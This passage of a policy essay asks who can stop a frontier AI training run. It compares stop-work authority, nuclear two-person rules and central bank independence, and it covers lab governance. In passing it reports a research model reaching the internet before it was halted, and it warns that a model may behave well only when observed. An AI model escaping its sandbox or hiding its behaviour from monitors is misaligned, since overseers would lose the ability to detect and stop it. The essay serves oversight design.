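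*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) is based on observing people at work rather than on focus groups, which record what people remember and are willing to say in front of colleagues. Havinga spent three months at a water company and accompanied six repair crews, with ten operators in total. The researchers counted a stop whenever a crew considered not finishing a job as planned, or decided not to.

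By that measure, operators who worked alone stopped often, handing over all or part of almost half their jobs to another crew. They usually did so because they had the wrong tools, needed more people or would have run past the end of the shift. They didn't have to justify the decision, and nobody thought less of them for it. They mostly saw it as a way to get the job done properly rather than as a safety decision.

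The company's safety checklists had much less effect. All but one crew said some checklist items were impossible, and they did the work anyway. Havinga saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement, when an operator found that a job lay beside a railway line and needed a railway observer. The operator knew the requirement without opening the list. Crews generally saw no point in stopping over an item if the next crew would face the same conditions. They were also less willing to stop when customers had no water, when they had already dug a hole, or when no replacement crew was free.

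The high count comes from one company, and many of the stops had little to do with danger, so it doesn't prove that people would stop a truly frightening job. But it fits with other evidence that Havinga and colleagues cite. Assertiveness training has made people readier to challenge their superiors in exercises, although the wider aviation programmes that included it have not been shown to improve safety.

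Airline pilots have a more precise rule but rarely follow it. An approach is *unstable* if the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up below a set height. Airline policy then generally requires a *go-around*, in which the crew climbs away and tries again. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent aviation body, reported in its *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) that 3 or 4 percent of approaches are unstable and that crews abandon only about 3 percent of those. The foundation also estimated that going around could have prevented 83 percent of the accidents in which aircraft ran off the runway.

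The project included a survey of 2,340 pilots, who each described an unstable approach they had continued or abandoned. Those who continued tended to see less risk, and many pilots thought the official criteria were unrealistic. Most unstable approaches end in a normal landing, and each one that does probably strengthens that view. Go-arounds also carry some risk. The foundation advised, in part, making the criteria more believable, for example by moving the final decision closer to the ground, instead of just telling pilots to obey the existing ones.

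At Toyota's car factories, stops are frequent and usually minor. A worker who spots a fault pulls a cord above the assembly line (some plants now use a button), which lights a signal and calls a team leader. The line keeps moving while the two of them try to fix the fault. If they haven't fixed it by the time the car reaches the end of the work station, that section of the line stops until they have. Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant reported that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift on average, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line.

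A Toyota worker who pulls the cord is asking for help, and if supervisors responded angrily, workers would soon stop pulling it. Pulling the cord also causes almost no disruption at first, so a worker can do it without being sure that anything is wrong. On Claymore, by contrast, the manager's first available step was to shut down the whole platform, which he had probably never had to do because of a fire on another platform.

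### Who can stop a training run

AI training runs often stop for technical reasons. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its largest run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, mostly by hardware failures, and that the machines still spent over 90 percent of the time on useful training. Engineers can restart a run from a saved copy, so in this respect it is more like Toyota's assembly line than an oil platform.

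OpenAI's incident on 20 September is the best public record of how long it takes to stop a run that looks dangerous. Within 15 minutes, the company's monitor flagged a research model that had reached the internet, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours after that, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), a report in the Brazilian business press. Staff were confused because an automatic stop they expected had not happened, and an engineer who believes a run has already stopped has no reason to stop it by hand.

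Published policies mostly give ordinary staff the right to complain. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough for development to go ahead. Other employees can read the full risk reports and can report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they like, to that officer or to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. At least one board member must be able to receive complaints about the officer. The board gets a summary every quarter. Anthropic promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public.

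These are good protections for someone reporting a breach. But the engineer in April may have found a danger that breaks no rule, and the policy doesn't let the engineer pause the run while someone investigates.

In 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee whose leadership rotates every year, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each kind of risk reported to its head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Whether or not the team was disbanded, an engineer working on a training run would have to persuade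 someone more senior to stop it.

Reporting a danger to executives may not stop the work when a launch date is close. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent to Sam Altman on 29 October. The letter, citing The New York Times, says two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the July break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter, executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the account is right, the two employees reported the danger to people with the power to act, but could not hold up the tests themselves.

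California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids large AI developers to punish certain employees for warning the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public. The protection covers only employees who work on assessing or managing the most serious risks, and it does not cover warnings to an outside safety group. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, but it does not give anyone the right to stop a run.

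### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. All three had worked on keeping AI models *monitorable*, so that people can see what a model is doing, partly by reading its written reasoning. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the July break-in.

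The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI's investigators suspected that the three had been passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, whom METR had hired to help with its investigation. The investigators asked to see the researchers' phones and found that some had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak, and all three deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

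OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its inquiry found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The company also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, in a statement quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A developer does have good reason to guard the design of its models. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, but it also excludes model designs from what its people should share.

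The researchers think OpenAI fired them for putting safety first. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, but that the company told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with them. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared. Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was her repeated access to an executive's email, although she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not a problem.

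Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what it found. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz observes that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers. He also quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. The post is decent evidence that OpenAI had tolerated open criticism for some time.

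None of the three had tried to stop a training run, so the case does not show how OpenAI would treat someone who did. It is still relevant because people use a right to stop work only if they trust that nobody will punish them. The researchers argued in their letter that such abrupt dismissals "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account were completely true, because employees who do not know which rule the three broke cannot be sure they are following it.

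Alder could avoid much of this by stating in advance which outside assessors its staff may talk to, through which channels and about what. Korbak has asked for clear rules of this kind. If Alder dismissed someone who had recently raised a safety concern or stopped a run, it could give the reasons in writing and let somebody outside the chain of command review them.

### A cord for a training run

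Alder might let anyone working on a training run pause it for up to four hours without asking permission. An engineer would save a copy of the model, and the pause would also apply to every other job using that model. A reviewer who was not responsible for the launch date would then let the run continue and briefly explain why in writing, or keep it paused until the outside assessor had looked at it.

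This would be cheap. Alder's 100,000 chips cost it $200,000 an hour. Suppose staff pause a 90-day run 30 times. The reviewer clears 25 of the pauses within an hour each, and the other five last the full four hours. Alder loses at most 45 hours, about 2 percent of the run, and $9 million of computing time. Its three-month lead over Birch shrinks by less than two days.

Managers would have to accept that most of these pauses will be false alarms and are still worth having. They could start by counting safety pauses together with the hardware faults that already interrupt training, so that one more restart attracts no attention. They should also worry if nobody paused training for months. The work might have been very safe, but staff might also have learned to keep quiet.

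The comparison with factories and oil rigs fails in several ways, one of which is that danger can be harder to see in AI training. A loose bolt is easy to spot, and even the Deepwater Horizon's crew had a pressure gauge, but an engineer watching a training run may see nothing wrong with a dangerous model, particularly if it has learned to behave well when observed. The dispute over monitorability at OpenAI is therefore also about whether staff will be able to see problems that justify stopping work. Written reasoning helped expose Mythos Preview's habits in February, but future designs may leave staff less of it to read.

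The danger is also rarely imminent in the offshore rule's sense. A model might help someone build a weapon a year after training ends. Alder's version would therefore need a wider definition of danger, such as any behaviour that the engineer can't explain and that would be serious if real. Oil workers who stop a job are also often protecting their own lives, while engineers at Alder who stop a run may be reducing the value of their own shares.

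Competition is a bigger problem when a pause lasts for months. The water crews stopped readily when another crew could finish the job with better tools, but carried on when the next crew would have faced the same conditions. An engineer at Alder who expects Birch to train the same kind of model with no more care is in the same position as the crews that carried on. By November, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to stop training more advanced models altogether, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), but neither company had announced such a halt. An engineer needs only to be worried to call a four-hour pause, but Alder could lose its lead during a nine-month halt, and few engineers would want to order one alone, even with a policy that promised not to punish them.

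## Requiring several people to agree: lessons from nuclear launch control

An engineer who would not dare to order a long halt alone might do so if several people shared the decision. The best-known example is nuclear launch control, where two officers must both turn a key to launch a missile. Such arrangements are good at preventing a junior officer from starting a war, but protect much less against the person in charge, who at Alder is the one most likely to want training to continue.

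### From the president to the missile

The president of the United States has *sole authority* to order the use of American nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can ask senior officers for advice but does not need their agreement, and neither they nor Congress can overrule the order. If Russian missiles were on their way, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

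Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, describes what would happen next:

1. The president chooses from a book of prepared strikes, which a military aide carries in a briefcase, and contacts a command centre, usually the one at the Pentagon.
2. Officers there *authenticate* the order by checking a code on a card that the president or an aide carries. This establishes who is giving the order, but not whether it is wise.
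3. The command centre sends the launch crews a message of about 150 characters. It contains the plan, the launch time, codes that prove the message is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons.
4. The crews compare the message with codes from a locked safe and turn their keys at the stated time.

Each crew for a land-based missile has two officers. At one former launch site, the switches are 12 feet apart so that one person cannot turn both, according to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*. Both officers must turn their keys to cast their crew's single vote, and a launch takes votes from two crews. But five crews share control of each squadron of 50 missiles, so even if three refused, the other two could launch the missiles. The other crews can also override one that tries to block an authorised launch, according to Wiese's Air Force article, *The myth of the big red button*. If each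 crew independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing, at least two would still vote to launch 81 percent of the time.

The *two-person rule* covers more than launching. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out zones around weapons and their critical parts where nobody may work alone. Both members of a team must have passed vetting, and two people with only interim clearance may not pair up. A second person is useful only if they understand the work and can see it. Each member must be able to recognise promptly when the other does something wrong, and a guard at the entrance may not count as the second person for someone inside.

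### Locks that do not bind the president

In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for all the nuclear weapons that the United States had sent, or would send, to NATO commands. A locked weapon would not work until somebody entered the right numbers. In a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims for the locks, none of which was to restrain the president: stopping a single deranged person, satisfying the legal requirement of American control, preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and making a captured weapon useless.

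Wiesner also pointed out that officials could keep the lock's numbers at any level of command. If they gave them to the American officer guarding the weapon, it would be as ready for use as it had been without a lock. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the code for America's land-based missiles was once eight zeros. The Air Force replied that nobody had ever used that code to enable a missile, which does not contradict Blair's claim.

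US nuclear controls stop subordinates from launching weapons without the president, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. People who suggest copying these controls often miss this limit. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes the authority to order a launch from the ability to carry one out. The two-person rule divides the ability among many people so that only the holder of the authority can use it. President Truman took sole authority partly to restrain his generals, after the army had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki under an order he had not written.

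A training lock that a chief executive can open has the same limit. Suppose Alder's computers need a code to run a large training job, and its chief executive keeps the code in a safe. The lock would stop an impatient researcher from restarting the run at night, but it would not stop the chief executive from carrying on in June.

Subordinates might refuse a launch order. American officers must disobey illegal orders, but the Congressional Research Service thinks legal doubts would more likely lead to consultation and a revised order than to a refusal. Launch crews in underground bunkers would not know why the president had given the order, so they could hardly judge whether it was legal. In 1974, the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, was so worried about President Nixon's behaviour that he told officers to check any launch order with him or the secretary of state. General Mark Milley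 asked for something similar in the last weeks of President Trump's first term. Knight-Boyle notes that officers would not have been obliged to obey either man. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, asks why, if people rely on somebody to veto a bad order, nobody has made the veto formal.

Some countries may require two senior leaders to agree to a nuclear launch. Wellerstein reports that in Israel the prime minister and the defence minister apparently both have to agree, and that another minister takes the second role when one person holds both posts. China is believed to require the agreement of the heads of two committees, but the same person currently heads both. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by giving one key to its chief executive and another to the chair of its safety committee, and then appointing the chief executive as chair.

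Knight-Boyle doubts that requiring a second person's agreement would restrain an American president, because the usual candidate is the defense secretary, whom the president appoints. A safety officer whom Alder's chief executive can dismiss is in a similar position. Anthropic also requires two people to make final decisions on risk assessments, but both work for the company.

### Always and never

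Nuclear weapons must always fire when the proper authority orders it and must never fire otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in his testimony to the US Senate, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). Measures that help meet one requirement often make the other harder to meet. If more officers can launch the weapons, a surprise attack is less likely to prevent retaliation, but a confused or disobedient officer is more likely to start a war.

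Similarly, a halt rule must always stop training when its trigger is met and never stop it otherwise. Alder faces the same trade-off between these requirements as launch control does, but it can restart a training run that it stopped by mistake, while nobody can recall a missile. Alder can therefore accept a fair number of unnecessary stops to avoid missing a necessary one.

This also answers a serious objection to shared control. Knight-Boyle points out that if a launch needed two people's consent and one was dead, unreachable or undecided, the United States might be unable to respond to an attack. Feaver calls this failing "impotent", and American planners spend heavily on spare command posts and aircraft to avoid it. A halt rule, however, should fail by stopping training, and if one of Alder's key-holders were unreachable, training would stop for a day or two.

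Requiring everyone's consent to proceed and letting anyone stop work both allow one determined person to halt a training run, but they differ when somebody does nothing. Under stop-work authority, training continues until a worried engineer speaks up, whereas under a consent rule it continues only if every key-holder signs. A key-holder who is uneasy, overworked or afraid of a quarrel can therefore halt the run by leaving the form unsigned. Alder needs both, because its engineers may notice something that no key-holder would see for a week.

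### What a third key adds

Suppose Alder's model has failed its test, Birch is three months behind, and three people each have a 90 percent chance of approving more training. If all three must approve and they decide independently, the chance that the run continues is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. Requiring three approvals instead of one therefore raises the chance of a halt from 10 percent to about 27 percent.

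The three key-holders may not decide independently. If they all own Alder shares and have just left the same anxious meeting, they will tend to approve or refuse together. If they always made the same decision, the run would continue 90 percent of the time, as it would with one key-holder.

| Rule | Chance of continuing if they decide independently | Chance if the same pressure moves them all |
|---|---|---|
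| One person decides | 90% | 90% |
| All three must approve | 73% | 90% |
| Any two can approve | 97% | 90% |
| Training stops only if all three want a halt | 99.9% | 90% |

The lower rows show that when committee members decide independently and each leans towards continuing, a majority vote is less likely to produce a halt than leaving the decision to one of them. Requiring unanimity to stop makes a halt almost impossible.

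Replacing two of the three key-holders with people who have less to gain would help much more than adding insiders. If Alder's own key-holder still approves with probability 0.9, but two outsiders each approve with probability 0.5, all three approve only 22.5 percent of the time. The key-holders should therefore have different employers and different incentives. An outside assessor that gets most of its income from Alder would meet only the first condition. Britain applies a modest version of this idea. According to Lewis and Tertrais, one military and one civilian official must authenticate a launch order.

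Requiring more people to agree does not always make a safeguard stronger, even if they are well chosen. Wellerstein warns that small groups are prone to groupthink, and that members of large groups may leave the responsibility to each other. If each of Alder's three signatories assumes that the other two have read the test results, all three may sign without reading them.

### Deciding in advance

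Nuclear-armed states have also tried to decide before a crisis whether to retaliate, so that an enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing the leader or cutting communications.

One way to make nuclear retaliation more credible is to delegate the authority to launch. In 1956, President Eisenhower gave American air defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against attacking bombers. By 1959, certain commanders could retaliate against a major attack if they could not reach the president in time. Standing orders known as "Furtherance" called for a full nuclear response against the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Retaliation became more credible because it no longer depended on the president surviving, but a commander's error could now start a war. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned in 1961 that a subordinate facing Russian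 forces could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he couldn't reach the president. President Johnson cut back the orders in 1968, on the unanimous advice of the officials he consulted, and the last known delegation ended in 1992.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which is often called a doomsday machine, although Lewis and Tertrais report that a fully automatic version never got beyond the idea. Leaders must switch Perimeter on, sensors must confirm nuclear explosions on Russian soil, and contact with the political and military leadership must be lost. Authority then passes to the officers on duty in a protected bunker, who can launch rockets that broadcast the order to the remaining forces. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* points out that the person on duty might be a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer. Perimeter makes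 retaliation believable even if Moscow is destroyed, but it risks letting faulty sensors and lost communications mislead someone with very little experience.

Valery Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter, said its purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. According to an account quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, a leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait when a warning was unclear. This is an insider's flattering explanation, but it would explain why the system was kept secret, since a device cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it.

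Each new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of every missile submarine, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the British government. The letter stays in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unread when the prime minister leaves office. The choices are said to include retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgement and joining an ally's forces. An enemy must allow for the possibility that the letter orders retaliation. The main danger is that a commander who has been out of contact wrongly concludes that Britain has been destroyed. Commanders reportedly check several signs, including whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

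A false alarm in 1983 shows how much the conditions for acting matter. On 26 September, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He thought a genuine first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing, so he reported a false alarm, though he later said he had been far from certain. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket engines.

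A machine that launched missiles on satellite warnings alone would have started a nuclear war that night. Perimeter, which entered service later, would probably not have reacted, because there were no explosions. A submarine commander would not have opened a letter, because the alarm lasted only minutes. Delegated authority seems the most vulnerable to a false alarm, since a commander who received such a warning just as his communications failed might have believed he was permitted to fire.

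A developer can automate a halt much more safely than a government can automate a launch, because a false alarm would delay training by only days. Petrov's discretion was valuable because he used it to prevent something irreversible. In June, Alder's managers would probably use theirs to explain away the test result, as the Deepwater Horizon's crew did with the pressure reading. Alder could let a failed or missing test stop the run automatically, and use human judgement to decide whether to restart.

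The comparison with nuclear weapons has a more basic limit, because deterrence depends on a believable threat to act, while a halt rule depends on a believable promise to stop. An enemy may hold back even if it sees only a one in ten chance that the British letter orders retaliation, because the consequences would be so terrible. If Birch sees a one in ten chance that Alder will stop, it will ignore the promise. A secret letter can therefore be enough for deterrence, but a halt rule has to be public and leave little doubt about what will happen.

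### Approval that lapses

Alder could combine these lessons in a rule under which permission to train runs out unless several people renew it. Moratoria on nuclear tests have often worked the other way round, with the halt expiring unless a government extended it. For a 90-day training run, the rule might work like this:

1. Three people hold keys. One works for Alder, one for an outside assessor that Alder cannot dismiss during the run, and one for a body with no financial interest in the result, such as a public safety institute.
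2. Each approval lasts 14 days. Two days before it expires, all three receive the latest test results, the monitors' alerts and a list of every pause that staff have called.
3. If any signature is missing at the deadline, the computers save a copy of the model and stop the run. It makes no difference whether the key-holder refused, fell ill or forgot.
4. Anyone who refuses explains why in writing within two days. Training stays off until all three have signed.
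5. Nobody may hold two keys or choose another key-holder, and the chief executive has no code that overrides the lock.

A company board or oversight trust could hold one of the keys, as long as the chief executive does not control it.

The rule would sometimes stop a safe run. If each key-holder wrongly withholds a signature 2 percent of the time, the chance of at least one unnecessary stop over the six renewals is about 30 percent. If each stop delays the run by three days, the average delay is about one day per run. Weekly renewals would raise the chance of an unnecessary stop to 52 percent, which is a reason not to make the renewal period too short.

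Renewals also give the key-holders several chances to stop a dangerous run. If each key-holder had a 90 percent chance of approving such a run at each renewal, independent of every other decision, the run would pass all six renewals only 15 percent of the time. The real figure would be much higher, because people who have signed twice will usually sign a third time unless something changes.

The rule can therefore fail through habit, and it can also fail if the key-holders lack expertise. The Air Force requires each member of a pair to be able to recognise a wrong act, and a key-holder who relies on Alder's summary of its own tests cannot do that. The two outsiders would need their own technical staff and direct access to the test results, and few organisations could currently provide both.

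A key-holder could also use the veto for purposes unrelated to safety, such as winning concessions from Alder or delaying a run on behalf of Birch. Requiring written reasons would make this easier to detect but might not prevent it. Alder's managers would probably respond by asking for an emergency override, which would defeat the purpose of the lock.

Staff would also look for ways around the lock. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to invent workarounds that their superiors don't know about or understand. Alder's researchers might split up a large run, or continue training a saved copy under another name. The rule would have to cover all the computing power the company uses for training, and somebody outside the company would have to check compliance.

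The most serious weakness is that Alder owns the computers. Its chief executive could order engineers to remove the lock, much as a president could order an officer to hand over a code. The engineers would know they were breaking the rule, and the other two key-holders would have good reason to tell the public, so a breach would be harder to hide but still possible. Alder's managers could also avoid an open breach by abolishing the three keys before the next run, unless somebody else has the power to stop them.

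## Giving the decision to a board, a trust or a government

Alder's managers can abolish any safeguard they control, so Alder might do better to give the decision to halt to somebody who gains less than they do from continuing to train. In the figures used earlier, Alder would gain $5 billion and lose $3 billion by training after a failed test, a net gain of $2 billion, while people outside the company faced an expected loss of about $19 billion. A decision-maker who gave outsiders' losses 11 percent of the weight of Alder's own would order the halt. Alder therefore needs somebody with ordinary concern for strangers, no Alder shares and a job that Alder's chief executive can't take away.

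### The conservative central banker

Economists have studied this kind of delegation most closely in central banks. A government can create a short boom by letting prices rise faster than firms and workers expected when they agreed on wages. Firms and workers know this, so they expect high inflation from the start, and the country gets the inflation without the boom. A promise of low inflation therefore has the same weakness as Alder's promise in January.

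Kenneth Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In a simplified version of the model, society wants to minimise

(y − k)² + χπ².

Here π is inflation, y is output compared with its normal level, k is how far above normal the government wants output to be, and χ is how much society dislikes inflation. Output rises when inflation exceeds expected inflation, πᵉ, and also moves with unpredictable shocks, u, so y = π − πᵉ + u. A policymaker who treats expectations as fixed produces, on average, inflation of k/χ and no extra output. A banker whose dislike of inflation is χ + δ produces average inflation of only k/(χ + δ).

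If k is 2 and χ is 0.5, inflation averages 4 percent. A banker with a δ of 0.5 cuts that to 2 percent, but lets half of each shock reach output instead of a third. Rogoff showed that society does best with a banker who is somewhat more averse to inflation than society is, and worse with one who cares only about inflation. Alder faces a similar trade-off, because a body that cared only about safety might never let training resume.

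Susanne Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, added that the government should keep the power to overrule the banker but face a penalty for using it. The banker then decides in ordinary times, and the government steps in only when the stakes are extreme. Alder's override should carry a penalty large enough that having a rival three months behind would not justify using it.

### Independence on paper

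*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 percent in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Countries with independent banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment. But the pattern doesn't prove that independence caused the low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries with a powerful financial industry opposed to inflation tend to have both independent central banks and low inflation.

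Legal independence also turned out to be a poor guide to inflation in much of the world. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) covers 72 countries. Stronger legal protection went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where a better predictor was how often the bank's governor changed. Argentina's law gave the governor a four-year term, but by custom governors resigned when the government changed, or even when the finance minister did.

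Turkey is a more recent example. Its central bank had been independent by law since 2001, but President Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, removed three governors in the 20 months to March 2021. He dismissed the third two days after a large rate rise. Inflation passed 80 percent the following year.

An outsider judging Alder should therefore look beyond its charter and ask who can dismiss the decision-maker, how often that has happened, and what followed the last time the decision-maker said no. A company board is also in a weaker position than a central bank, which sets the interest rate itself, because the board has to rely on managers to halt a training run.

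### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. On paper, few company boards were better placed to resist commercial pressure, because the board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the business and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Altman had helped design this arrangement, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

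Altman was back five days later. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them held shares in the company, which was worth more than $80 billion but would have been worth far less if everyone had left. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, signed the letter too. Only one of those four kept his seat on the new board.

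Nobody disputed the board's legal right to dismiss Altman. Microsoft and the staff had leverage because together they could have left the board in charge of a company with almost no employees. The directors made this easier by giving almost no public reasons for the dismissal, so employees who might have sympathised with them had little basis for doing so.

According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. But a board that ordered a nine-month halt could easily meet the same resistance, since Alder's engineers could leave for Birch and continue the work there. The board could best protect itself in January by publishing the conditions for a halt, getting senior staff and the main computing suppliers to accept them, and committing to release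 the test results when it acts.

### What OpenAI's safety committee can stop

In October 2025, OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have opposed the conversion, and each set conditions before allowing it. Delaware's statement of no objection and California's memorandum of understanding with the company include several conditions relevant to halting AI development.

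- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but only observes meetings of the company's board.
- The committee can require safety measures up to and including halting the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

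The second condition is unusually strong. Under it, the directors may not lawfully count G, the gain from carrying on, in Alder's June calculation. However, the committee is explicitly given power over releases, not training. Somebody could argue that stopping a training run is also a safety measure, but the committee would lose time if it had to win that argument in June, with a run under way.

It is also hard for outsiders to tell how independent the committee is in practice, because its proceedings are confidential. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cited that confidentiality in 2025 when he declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever held back a release.

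The conditions could also change. One critic of the restructuring told Fortune (2026) that if the structure got in the way of selling shares to the public, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Even so, the agreement is a better safeguard than an internal policy, because to change it OpenAI has to persuade two elected officials who own no shares in the company.

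### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave part of its power to an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before it had a crisis. The trust has five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, and Anthropic describes arrangements meant to keep them from having a financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Trustees originally served one-year terms and chose their own successors. One year is much shorter than a typical central bank governor's term, and research on those governors suggests that trustee turnover is worth tracking.

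Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. To force a halt against the wishes of management, the trustees would have to learn of the danger, replace directors who refused to act, and then rely on the new board to give the order or appoint someone who would. This is slower than the route open to OpenAI's board, which could dismiss its chief executive in an afternoon and still lost the confrontation that followed.

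The board must consult the trust before changing the Responsible Scaling Policy but does not need its consent. The trust does have a veto in one situation, the one Alder faces in June. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors would create similar dangers anyway, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide and inform both bodies afterwards. The officer also makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so one of the two people who want to go ahead may decide whether they need the trust's permission.

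The trust's designers also let a large enough majority of stockholders change its powers without the trustees' agreement. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the required majority was to grow over time because the need for commitment would increase as the technology became more powerful. This is close to Lohmann's recommendation of an override that becomes harder to use. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a reading of the company's charter from 2025, concluded that the trust would be well protected against changes to the charter once it had elected three of the five directors, but perhaps not against changes to its own founding agreement.

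Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 shifted power towards its founders. The seven founders now control a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Publicly sold shares carry the other 49.9 percent, however many the company issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, so four founders can outvote every other investor. The trust still elects most of the board, and the founders' share counts in the election of the remaining directors.

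This makes a repeat of November 2023 less likely in one respect, since outside shareholders cannot vote to make a halted company resume development. But it also gives the founders more protection. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also thinks the trustees look well suited to general corporate governance but not to AI safety. If he is right about the voting rules, the founders and employees, who would have to accept a halt, can remove the trust that might impose it.

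Another sign of closeness is the makeup of the board's nominating committee. Stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from making this committee independent because the trust controls the board. The company has used the exemption to appoint its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

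### What Anthropic told its investors

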